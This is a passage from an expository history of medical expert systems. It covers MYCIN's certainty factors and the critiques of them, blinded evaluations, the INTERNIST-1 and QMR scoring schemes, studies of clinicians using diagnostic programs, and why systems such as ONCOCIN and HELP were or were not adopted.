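Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the model described how doctors think or how they ought to think. The team answered that it did neither, as they wanted a program that made decisions as good as an expert's and that doctors could understand. Suppes persuaded Shortliffe to tie the certainty numbers to probability, which gave later critics something definite to examine.

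Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan defined the certainty factor as a change in probability, measured as a share of the largest change possible. If evidence moves the probability of a conclusion from p to q, then

- for a rise, CF = (q − p) / (1 − p)
- for a fall, CF = (q − p) / p

A rise from 20% to 60% covers half the distance to certainty, so its certainty factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. For a fall from 20% to 5%, the certainty factor is −0.15 / 0.2 = −0.75. In practice, the specialists rarely worked out p and q. They gave the certainty factor directly when asked, for example, how strongly a finding confirmed a conclusion.

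### Adding up the evidence

When two rules led to the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors, x and y:

- both positive: x + y(1 − x)
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs)
- both negative: as for two positives, with a minus sign in front of the result

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, their combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule adds half of the 0.4 that separates the first rule's certainty from 1. If a third rule counts against the conclusion with −0.4, the result is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

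The division in the second formula was added to correct a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the first total to 0.999. A single contrary rule of −0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, and the program discarded a conclusion that almost all the evidence supported. Bill van Melle, a member of the team, introduced the revised formula, which the group adopted in about 1977. For the same evidence, it gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

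The formula for combining positive evidence approaches 1 quickly, even when every rule is weak. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.3 each combine to about 0.97 (1 − 0.7^10). If the rules partly repeat one another, this counts the same evidence more than once, which is the error that made the early Bayesian programs overconfident. The MYCIN team considered damping the formula but never did, because the program seldom had many rules for one conclusion.

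### What would 0.97 mean?

Barclay Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, objected to ranking conclusions by their certainty factors. (He worked at Massachusetts General Hospital and is not the Adams of the eight-hospital study.) Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first has a certainty factor of 0.5 and the second has 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changed a probability, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the resulting probability. Adams noted that the ranking would be correct if every hypothesis started with the same probability.

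Adams also showed that much of the model was ordinary probability theory with hidden assumptions. The formula for favourable evidence follows from the theory if the findings are independent in the whole population as well as among patients with and without the disease. This is stricter than the assumption in the Leeds program, and it severely limits the numbers an expert may choose. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 raises this to eight in 11. Under Adams's assumptions, a second finding multiplies the probability by the same amount whether or not the first is present. That amount can't exceed 11/8, or the combined probability would pass 100%, so the second finding's certainty factor is capped at just under 0.04. A specialist asked about the second finding alone could easily say 0.5 without noticing the contradiction.

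David Heckerman, also at Stanford, found that the definition and the combining formula contradict each other. Under the definition, the final probability depends on the order in which a doctor learns two facts, which it should not. His 1986 paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* gives the example of a hypothesis with a probability of 40% and two pieces of evidence, with certainty factors of +0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. In the opposite order, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%.

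MYCIN's revised formula gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 in either order. By the definition, a value of 0.4 would raise a probability of 40% to 64%, which matches neither of the other answers.

Heckerman kept the sensible properties of the combining formula, such as giving the same result whatever the order of the findings, and looked for a new definition that fitted them. He proved that every definition that fits is a transformation of the likelihood ratio. The simplest divides the ratio minus one by the ratio plus one, so a finding four times as common with the disease as without it gets 3/5, or 0.6. This definition also gives the expert a clear question to answer: how probable would this finding make a hypothesis that started at 50%? An answer of 80% corresponds to 0.6.

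Another of these transformations reproduces MYCIN's revised formula exactly. For favourable evidence, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/LR, where LR is the likelihood ratio. Under this transformation, MYCIN's arithmetic is the same multiplication that the Salt Lake City and Leeds programs used, but without the prior.

The missing prior matters a great deal. The ten rules of 0.3 can be applied again to an organism with a prior of 1%. Under this reading, each rule has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, and ten independent rules have a combined ratio of 35. That raises the odds from 0.01 to 0.36, a probability of 26%. Under the original definition, the same total of 0.97 would mean a probability of 97%, so a doctor who saw 0.97 could not have known whether it meant 26% or 97%.

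Even a consistent reading of the certainty numbers requires the findings to be independent among patients who have the condition and, separately, among those who do not. Heckerman showed that this generally fails when there are more than two possibilities and only one can be true, as in MYCIN's main task of identifying one organism from a long list. Suppose the organism must be A, B or C. Among patients without C, a finding that rules out B leaves only A, and a finding that rules out A leaves only B. Independence would then require the next finding to occur as often with A as with B, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

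MYCIN also handled chains of rules badly, because it ignored any rule whose condition was probably false. In Heckerman's example, one rule is that an extrovert is somewhat likely to do social work (0.4), and another is that people who like hiking alone are probably not extroverts (−0.5). MYCIN would conclude nothing about whether a solitary hiker does social work. But someone who believes the first rule will usually also believe that introverts are less likely to do social work. If that belief has a certainty factor of −0.4, a consistent calculation gives −0.2 for the hiker.

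### The team's reply

The MYCIN team accepted much of this criticism. Shortliffe had noted several of the same faults in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. In the memo, he outlined five alternative models and argued for seriously considering one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's advice was already very good. Some members also preferred to ask specialists for one number per rule, even though a method that needed two or more would have been sounder.

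They also had an answer to the objection about priors. When many organisms are possible, each has a small prior probability, so the certainty factor is close to the final probability. For example, a rise from 2% to 50% gives a certainty factor of 0.49. This is reasonable for identifying an organism, but MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where at least one answer must have a prior of 50% or more.

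The ranking problem mattered less for MYCIN because it recommended treatment for a group of likely causes, not just the top one. Adams thought the program avoided the worst effects because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He doubted that the method would work as well in many other fields.

Emails from 1976, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, show that the team had not settled what the numbers meant. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, used values such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 so that many small clues could together pass the threshold. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, asked how evidence too weak to count could be sorted precisely into three grades.

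Clancey also tested the idea that rules can stand alone. He wrote three rules about whether it would rain, based on a forecast with a 20% chance of rain (0.1), many clouds (0.1) and the fact that it was summer (−0.9). The original formula combined these numbers to give −0.71, but he judged the certainty to be +0.5 given all three facts. Clouds and a forecast of rain meant more to him in summer, when he expected neither, than in winter. Van Melle's later formula would have given −0.88, which is even further from his judgement.

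Another member, Jan Aikins, worried that exact definitions would lead specialists elsewhere to disagree with the numbers. Yu replied that this was an advantage, because outsiders could then criticise the rules. Yu had the better argument, because outcomes can show that a number is wrong only if the number has a defined meaning. If 0.8 is defined as an 80% probability, for example, it is wrong if the event happens half the time.

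A certainty factor could also express a specialist's doubts about the rule itself. A value of 0.2 might mean a fairly exact rise in probability, or that the specialist suspected a connection but was only 20% sure of it. The specialists favoured two values, 0.8 and 0.2, and seldom used negative ones. The team suspected that the specialists liked 0.2 because it was the lowest number that would have an effect in the program, in which case they chose it to suit the threshold rather than to reflect what they had seen in patients.

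### Did the exact numbers matter?

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper used ten meningitis cases to test how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact certainty factors. They rounded the factor on every rule to coarser scales. Five intervals left only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 as positive values, three left 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and two left 0.5 and 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with different drugs |
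|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The program's choice of drugs changed much less often than its list of organisms. Even the crudest scale, which changed the list in nine cases out of ten, left the treatment the same in seven. The team's explanation was that one antibiotic works against many organisms, so the program can change the list and still choose the same drug. Many conclusions also came from a single rule, which left few numbers to combine.

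The experiment supports the claim that specialists did not need to choose carefully between 0.7 and 0.8. But rounding moves some numbers up and others down, so it does not test what happens when a specialist consistently overrates the evidence. The experiment also covered only ten cases, and seeing no change in ten is compatible with a true rate of change of about one in four.

Clancey and Cooper's result also shows nothing about calibration, because they compared MYCIN with itself. To check calibration, they would have needed first to decide what frequency a certainty factor of 0.8 was supposed to predict, and then to compare the predictions with the laboratory's later findings. Because the treatment was stable, MYCIN could prescribe well with certainty factors that were badly wrong, so good prescriptions are weak evidence that the factors were accurate.

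### A blinded test against specialists

The same ten cases came from the best-known evaluation of MYCIN, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). Yu, Fagan and colleagues designed it to avoid the weaknesses of an earlier study on blood infections, in which the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers wrote a summary of each patient up to the start of treatment and entered it into MYCIN. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow training in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a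 tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer was involved. They first stated their own choice of treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
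|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Although the overall differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant, this does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The results suggest that it prescribed about as well as specialists working from the same written summaries. Blinding protected the comparison from bias due to the judges' feelings about computers or to Yu's role in writing meningitis rules for the program he was evaluating.

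The written summaries made the test easier in one respect, because MYCIN received findings that others had already collected and organized. In Salt Lake City and Leeds, the programs' accuracy depended heavily on who had examined the patient. MYCIN's score therefore does not show how well it would have done with a tired junior doctor answering its questions. Yu and colleagues called for trials in a clinical setting, but MYCIN never came into routine use.

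### When the judges disagree

MYCIN's rating of 65% is consistent with expert-level performance. The specialists also found more than a third of the best faculty member's prescriptions unacceptable, so the missing 35% can't all be MYCIN's mistakes.

In three of the ten cases, a majority of judges did not approve MYCIN's prescription, which was penicillin alone each time. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of the eight judges also chose penicillin. The other four rated penicillin alone as unacceptable and preferred to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. In the other two cases, most judges wanted two drugs. MYCIN's prescriptions would have been effective against the organism in all ten cases, so the judges were objecting to the risk of giving only penicillin before the organism was known.

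Checking prescriptions against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified is more objective, but doctors can meet that standard by prescribing more drugs than necessary. Like MYCIN, the physicians who treated these patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra antibiotics can have toxic effects and lead to further infections. MYCIN covered the same organisms with fewer drugs. The laboratory standard does not measure this advantage, and cautious judges may have counted it against MYCIN.

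Agreement with experts is a reasonable way to compare prescribers judged by the same panel, but a poor measure of how often any of them is right. A panel may share a habit that later turns out to be mistaken, and a program built from similar experts' rules would score well by repeating it. Agreement also cannot test stated confidence, because the judges rated the drugs MYCIN chose and would have given the same ratings whatever its certainty factors were.

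### From rules to belief networks

Shortliffe later joined Heckerman in recommending belief networks as a replacement for certainty factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, they argue that a belief network resembles the certainty-factor model but rests on probability theory and avoids many of that model's limitations.

A belief network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows that show which facts directly affect which others. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Leaving out an arrow is a claim about independence, which anyone who knows the medicine can see and dispute. In MYCIN, such claims were implicit in the formula for combining certainty numbers.

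In the earlier example of two partly overlapping findings, simple multiplication gave 80%, but the correct probability was 67%. A network gives 67% because it has an arrow from the first finding to the second, and the second finding's table lists how often it occurs in patients who have the first, both with and without the disease.

Networks can also account for the way confirming one cause of a finding can make another less likely. Suppose an infection and a drug reaction each affect 10% of patients, independently, and that each always causes a fever and nothing else does. Fever then occurs in 19% of patients, so a patient with a fever has a 10/19, or 53%, chance of infection. If the doctor learns that this patient has the drug reaction, that fully explains the fever, and the chance of infection returns to 10%. A MYCIN rule leading from fever to infection would contribute the same certainty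 factor before and after that discovery, unless the rule included an exception for drug reactions.

This approach requires more than one number per rule, but far fewer than a complete table would. If each of 20 yes-or-no findings depends only on whether the patient has the disease and on one other finding, four probabilities per finding are enough, for a total of 80.

Heckerman and his colleagues compared three ways of handling uncertainty in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue samples. The first was Bayes' rule, with findings assumed independent within each disease. The second, a relative of certainty factors, also assumed that findings were independent among patients without the disease. The third drew on Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows evidence to support a group of diseases without dividing that support among its members. Bayes'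 rule gave the most accurate diagnoses. The certainty-factor method's poorer result fits Heckerman's argument about three or more possibilities, since the pathologist must choose among dozens of diseases. The group later used a belief network in Pathfinder to represent findings that overlap.

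## Did diagnostic programs for the whole of internal medicine help doctors?

MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, and Pathfinder covered diseases of the lymph nodes. A doctor with a puzzling patient may not know which branch of medicine the problem belongs to, or therefore which specialised program to consult. For this reason, a group at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s built INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its medical knowledge came mainly from Jack Myers, a physician whom other clinicians consulted about their hardest cases. He worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student.

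### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

The program had a profile of each disease, listing the findings (symptoms, signs and test results) that occur with it. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years to compile.

Each finding in a disease's profile had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, showed how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, showed how often patients with the disease had the finding. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis had a frequency of 4 because most patients with the disease have a fever, but an evoking strength of 0 because fever has so many other causes. Each finding also had a third number, the import, which was the same for every disease and showed how important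 it was to explain the finding in any patient.

The program converted these numbers into points:

| Value | Evoking strength, if the disease explains a finding | Frequency, if an expected finding is absent | Import, if the disease leaves a finding unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

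For example, a patient might have jaundice, fever, a tender liver, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and a recent history of drinking. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, these findings are worth 4, 1, 10, 10 and 10 points, or 35 in total. The disease loses 15 points if the patient has a normal appetite, because most people with it don't want to eat. One unexplained finding with an import of 2 takes off another 6, leaving a score of 14. A disease could also get a bonus if it was linked to one the program had already diagnosed.

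### Separating rivals from companions

Patients in internal medicine often have several diseases at once, so the highest-scoring diseases might be competing explanations or might all be present. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if one explained no finding that the other left unexplained. Otherwise, it allowed that both might be present.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever and a swollen knee. Disease A explains the jaundice and fever, B explains only the jaundice, and C explains only the knee. A and B are competitors, since adding B to A explains nothing more. A and C together explain more than either does alone, so the patient may have both.

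The program accepted the leading disease if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise it asked questions. With two to four diseases within 45 points of each other, it chose questions likely to separate their scores, and with five or more it tried to rule some out. If the questions ran out, it listed the remaining diseases in order without choosing one. Once it had accepted a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain and repeated the process on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis if later evidence contradicted it.

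### Points and probabilities

The designers chose the threshold of 90 points, which was not a probability, because it was slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. The total score also depended on how many findings the user had entered, so 100 points could be strong support in one patient and weak support in another.

*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) compares the frequency number to sensitivity and the evoking strength to positive predictive value. A predictive value already reflects how common a disease is, so adding several evoking strengths counts that several times. Overlapping findings made this overcounting worse. Raised bilirubin in the blood usually comes with bilirubin in the urine, but each added 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Miller and colleagues acknowledged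 that such pairs gave the most common explanation too much weight.

In 1991, a group led by Michael Shwe that included David Heckerman recast the same knowledge as a belief network, QMR-DT. (QMR, or Quick Medical Reference, was INTERNIST-1's successor, and DT stands for "decision-theoretic".) The network had a layer of diseases and a layer of findings, with an arrow from each disease to every finding in its profile. Each disease had a prior probability, and the five-point frequencies became probabilities that a disease would cause a finding. The evoking strengths no longer had to be judged separately, because Bayes' rule gives the predictive value from the priors and frequencies.

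For patients with more than one disease, the network used a rule called noisy-OR, under which a finding is absent only if none of the patient's diseases causes it. If one disease causes fever in 80% of patients and another causes it in 50%, a patient with both has a 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% chance of fever. The network could therefore evaluate combinations of diseases, whereas INTERNIST-1 had to diagnose them one at a time.

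The result was a real probability that researchers could compare with outcomes, but it was not necessarily accurate. The frequencies still came from a coarse scale, and no arrows linked the findings to each other, so bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine still counted as separate evidence.

### Nineteen cases from Boston

The 1982 evaluation tested the program on 19 cases from clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In these conferences, an expert works through a difficult case from the written record before a pathologist reveals the answer. Miller and colleagues compared the program's diagnoses with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and the experts who had discussed the cases.

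| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, stated tentatively | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program found 25 (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). This was impressive for a program that worked by adding up points, but the selection of cases helped it. The researchers had reviewed 42 cases and dropped 23 because INTERNIST-1 had no profile for at least one major diagnosis. Doctors using the program in a hospital could not have excluded such patients in advance.

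The table also allows a rough check of the program's confidence. INTERNIST-1 was right on 17 of the 22 diagnoses it accepted outright (77%), and 8 of the 14 times it only put a disease at the top of an unresolved list (57%). The 90-point lead therefore seems to have been some indication that a diagnosis was correct. The program's firm diagnoses were about as reliable as the clinicians' (74% right) and the discussants' (73%), although it made fewer of them. There were too few diagnoses to show a difference between the three.

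The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, the program diagnosed a brain disturbance caused by liver failure and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. In another case, it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach and diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

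### The case against the oracle

A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program worked through its questions. In 1990, Miller and Fred Masarie argued against this way of working in *The demise of the "Greek Oracle" model for medical diagnostic systems*. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the program makes the whole diagnosis, and the doctor only supplies findings and receives the result.

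Their objection was partly about what doctors need. Miller recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. A doctor may only want to find one fact or check one suspicion, and an hour-long consultation is a poor way to do either. The doctor also knows things about the patient that never reach the program. The INTERNIST-1 vocabulary, for instance, could not describe the order in which symptoms appeared.

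QMR, which ran on a personal computer, used the same disease profiles in different ways. A doctor could look up which findings best confirm lupus, or enter a suspected diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained and which expected ones were missing. QMR could also suggest diagnoses from a few findings, and it still offered a full analysis of a case. Miller treated the clinician as the most important part of the system. If he was right, testing a program alone cannot show whether it is useful, but most researchers continued to test programs that way.

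### Four programs and their long lists

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested QMR and three commercial rivals, Iliad, DXplain and Meditel. Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City, which had built the early heart program, developed Iliad, and Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and the program returned a ranked list of diagnoses. Researchers later reused some of the cases to test language models.

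Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. No program was best on every measure. The rest of the list was often less useful. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016), a review of 36 articles, gives results for 63 of the cases. The experts considered 46% of one program's suggestions appropriate, but only 21% to 26% of the other three programs'. The programs listed only 27% to 39% of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists, but each added about two per case that the experts had not thought of and agreed were relevant.

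These studies counted a program as "correct" if the right disease was anywhere on its list, so a program could improve its score by making the list longer. Studies in the review found that QMR listed 48.5 diagnoses on average and Meditel more than 40. In an example from Miller, the user enters only fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and QMR lists 135 possible diagnoses.

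If a quarter of the diagnoses on a list of 40 are reasonable, the doctor still has to find those ten and decide which one the patient has, which is much of the work the doctor wanted help with. The ranking helps only if the correct diagnosis is near the top. In *Effectiveness of the Quick Medical Reference as a diagnostic tool* (Lemaire, Schaefer and colleagues, 1999), two physicians entered data from the charts of 154 patients who had come to hospital with an undiagnosed illness. QMR's first five diagnoses included the correct one in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other. A doctor who read only those five would have missed the correct diagnosis in most cases, and one who read further might have ordered tests for diseases the patient did not have.

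### What happened when doctors used them

The largest study of doctors using these programs took place at three American medical schools that had not helped to develop them. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) included 72 faculty physicians, 72 senior residents and 72 fourth-year medical students. Half of the participants used QMR and half used Iliad. After training, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. They listed their diagnoses in order, consulted the program and then made a new list.

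The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it. That gain of six points is the difference between two larger movements:

| | Correct diagnosis listed afterwards | Not listed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 |

Participants gained the correct diagnosis about twice as often as they lost it. Those who began without the correct diagnosis gained it in 20% of cases (232 of 1,171), and those who began with it lost it in 15% (117 of 764). According to Riches and colleagues, the losses were similar with both programs, at 6.3% of all cases with Iliad and 5.8% with QMR.

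The study had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so some of the gains and some of the losses may have come from thinking about the case a second time. The figures also don't show whether participants who dropped a correct diagnosis did so because the program ranked something else higher. Later experiments that deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice address that question more directly.

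Students, who have more to gain from a reminder that a disease exists, benefited more than residents and faculty, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). QMR improved the score for the quality of the whole list by 0.45 standard deviations, and Iliad improved it by 0.20. Iliad printed an estimated probability beside each diagnosis, while QMR used five-point scales like those of INTERNIST-1. The comparison does not show that the probabilities made Iliad less helpful, because the two programs differed in many other ways, including the diseases they covered.

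### Why the program's accuracy was a poor guide

Riches and colleagues found the same contrast across the field. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases on average, with individual studies ranging from 25% to 98%. But in the five studies that compared clinicians before and after using a program, they improved by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the reviewers doubted that this mattered clinically.

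An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors find the right diagnosis in 40 of 100 cases and a program lists it in 70. If those 70 include all 40 that the doctors got right, the program can help in only 30. If doctors recognise the right suggestion in 40% of those 30, they gain 12 correct diagnoses. If they also abandon six of their original correct diagnoses, they finish with 46, close to the result Friedman and his colleagues found.

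Now suppose the developers lengthen the list so that it includes the right diagnosis in 80 cases, but doctors recognise it only 25% of the time because they have more to read. The program can now help in 40 cases, and the doctors gain 10. If they still lose six, they finish with 44 correct diagnoses, fewer than with the shorter list, even though the program is more accurate.

Riches and colleagues cite two studies in which the program listed the right diagnosis and clinicians ignored it. A program may also be less accurate when a doctor enters the findings than when a developer does. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a study of the children's diagnosis program ISABEL, describes an earlier test in which the program included the final diagnosis in 95% of cases, but one of the developers had entered the findings. A doctor who does not know the program may leave out a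 finding it needs and so weaken the results, as trainees' examinations did in Salt Lake City.

Timing may also matter, since a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has less reason to read a list of others. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports an online trial in which 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions. Others gave their own diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out. A third group had no help. Compared with no help, the early list raised accuracy by a statistically significant six percentage points. The late list raised it by less, and that gain could have been due to chance. However, the trial's margins of error are too wide to establish that early advice is better than late. QMR and Iliad mostly gave late advice, because a doctor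 had to recognise the need for help and collect the findings before opening the program.

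## Why were some systems adopted and others abandoned?

A program's accuracy explains surprisingly little about whether it survived. MYCIN, QMR and Iliad were consultation programs, which a doctor had to seek out and enter data into. Most of the decision support that hospitals kept uses patient data already in the computer and gives advice while the doctor is doing something else, such as ordering a drug.

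### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's designers planned from the start to test it on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, reports that they never did and that they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. They expected doctors to reject MYCIN, but gave up on it before doctors had the chance.

Another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives their reasons. The team had evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices. Any who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy.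 The team considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory's computers, but lacked the resources and doubted that a research machine could ever be reliable enough for a hospital.

MYCIN was abandoned partly for reasons unrelated to its users. Two of the doctors who supplied its rules were leaving Stanford. Funding to extend its medical knowledge was hard to get once the program was large and competent, and the computer scientists preferred to fix its technical faults in a new system. Within about five years MYCIN's advice was out of date, because a new generation of cephalosporin antibiotics had changed the treatment of common infections. A hospital that had adopted it would have needed someone to keep rewriting the rules.

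### What doctors said they wanted

The team had assumed that doctors would accept a program only if it could explain its advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, put this to 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who answered a mailed questionnaire. They rated how important various abilities were in a consultation program, on a scale from −2 to +2:

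| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

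The doctors did not expect perfection, and most did not fear for their jobs. Of 17 possible effects, they thought only three likely: more government control, higher costs, and patients blaming the program for errors. Surgeons were the least welcoming, accepting an average of 4.4 of eight proposed uses of computers, compared with 6.0 among physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics.

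The course made doctors more demanding. Among the half who repeated the questionnaire afterwards, the average importance rating rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while their acceptance of computers, already high, barely changed.

These answers may not apply widely. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to think a national survey would differ much, but they admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty, since nearly everyone in the sample had some tie to a university. Only 41% of the doctors who received the questionnaire by post returned it. Private practitioners, the intended users of many such programs, had lower expectations than academics. Few respondents had ever used the programs they were describing.

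None of the 15 statements covered whether a program should report its confidence to the doctor.

*Why doctors don't use computers*, a survey of medical students, residents and practising physicians, found that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital's computer system. Practising physicians were more worried than students and residents about how computers would affect their professional role.

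### Replacing a task instead of adding one

The Stanford group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. They chose the field partly because the rules already existed in written trial protocols. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using the program in May 1981.

At each visit, a doctor in this clinic had to complete a flow sheet, a paper form recording the patient's test results and treatment. ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen. The doctor could enter the data in any order and leave most fields blank if they seemed irrelevant, while a second program worked out the treatment. A recommendation was usually ready by the time the form was complete, and the doctor could accept or change it. The process took five to seven minutes and replaced work the doctor had done by hand. Doctors needed only half an hour of training to use the system.

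The designers also left out inexact reasoning at first so that they could have a working program soon. As a result, the group's first program to reach a clinic did not use the certainty factors that had caused so much argument over MYCIN.

The Leeds abdominal pain program added to the work of emergency department staff, who had to fill in a form and then use the computer, often at night. In 1987, a year after the favourable results from eight English hospitals, seven health districts in the North Western region of England introduced it on trial. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine care. Clyma and Lancaster interviewed each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and the clerical staff. They identified three main causes: consultants did not support the program, junior doctors disliked it, and there was too little clerical help.

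Interviews of this kind record what people involved in a failed project blame for it, which may not be the whole cause. But the third complaint fits the eight-hospital study, where research assistants often ran the program for the doctors. A district that adopted the program without such assistants got a system that was harder to use than the one the researchers had tested.

### HELP: advice that starts with the data

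Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City took the opposite approach. Their early success with the heart defect program brought in a grant for a computing centre at LDS Hospital, where they connected computers to the intensive care monitors. *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999) describes an incident there that changed their plans. The computer had turned on a yellow light to indicate an abnormal trend in a patient recovering from heart surgery. Warner found the nurse measuring the patient's blood pressure with an arm cuff, although a catheter in the other arm was already recording it. She had all the data but could not interpret it. When Warner reviewed the figures with the surgeons, they realised that blood was collecting around the heart and took the patient back to the operating room.

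The group built HELP so that the computer would recognise such a pattern the next time. It stores laboratory results, drug orders, nurses' observations and readings from monitors in one database. Storing a new item triggers any rule that uses it. If the laboratory reports a dangerously high blood potassium of 6.2, the system pages the patient's nurse. Other rules run at set times. Nobody has to suspect a problem or open a program, and in the 1990s physicians mostly read the data and entered little of it themselves.

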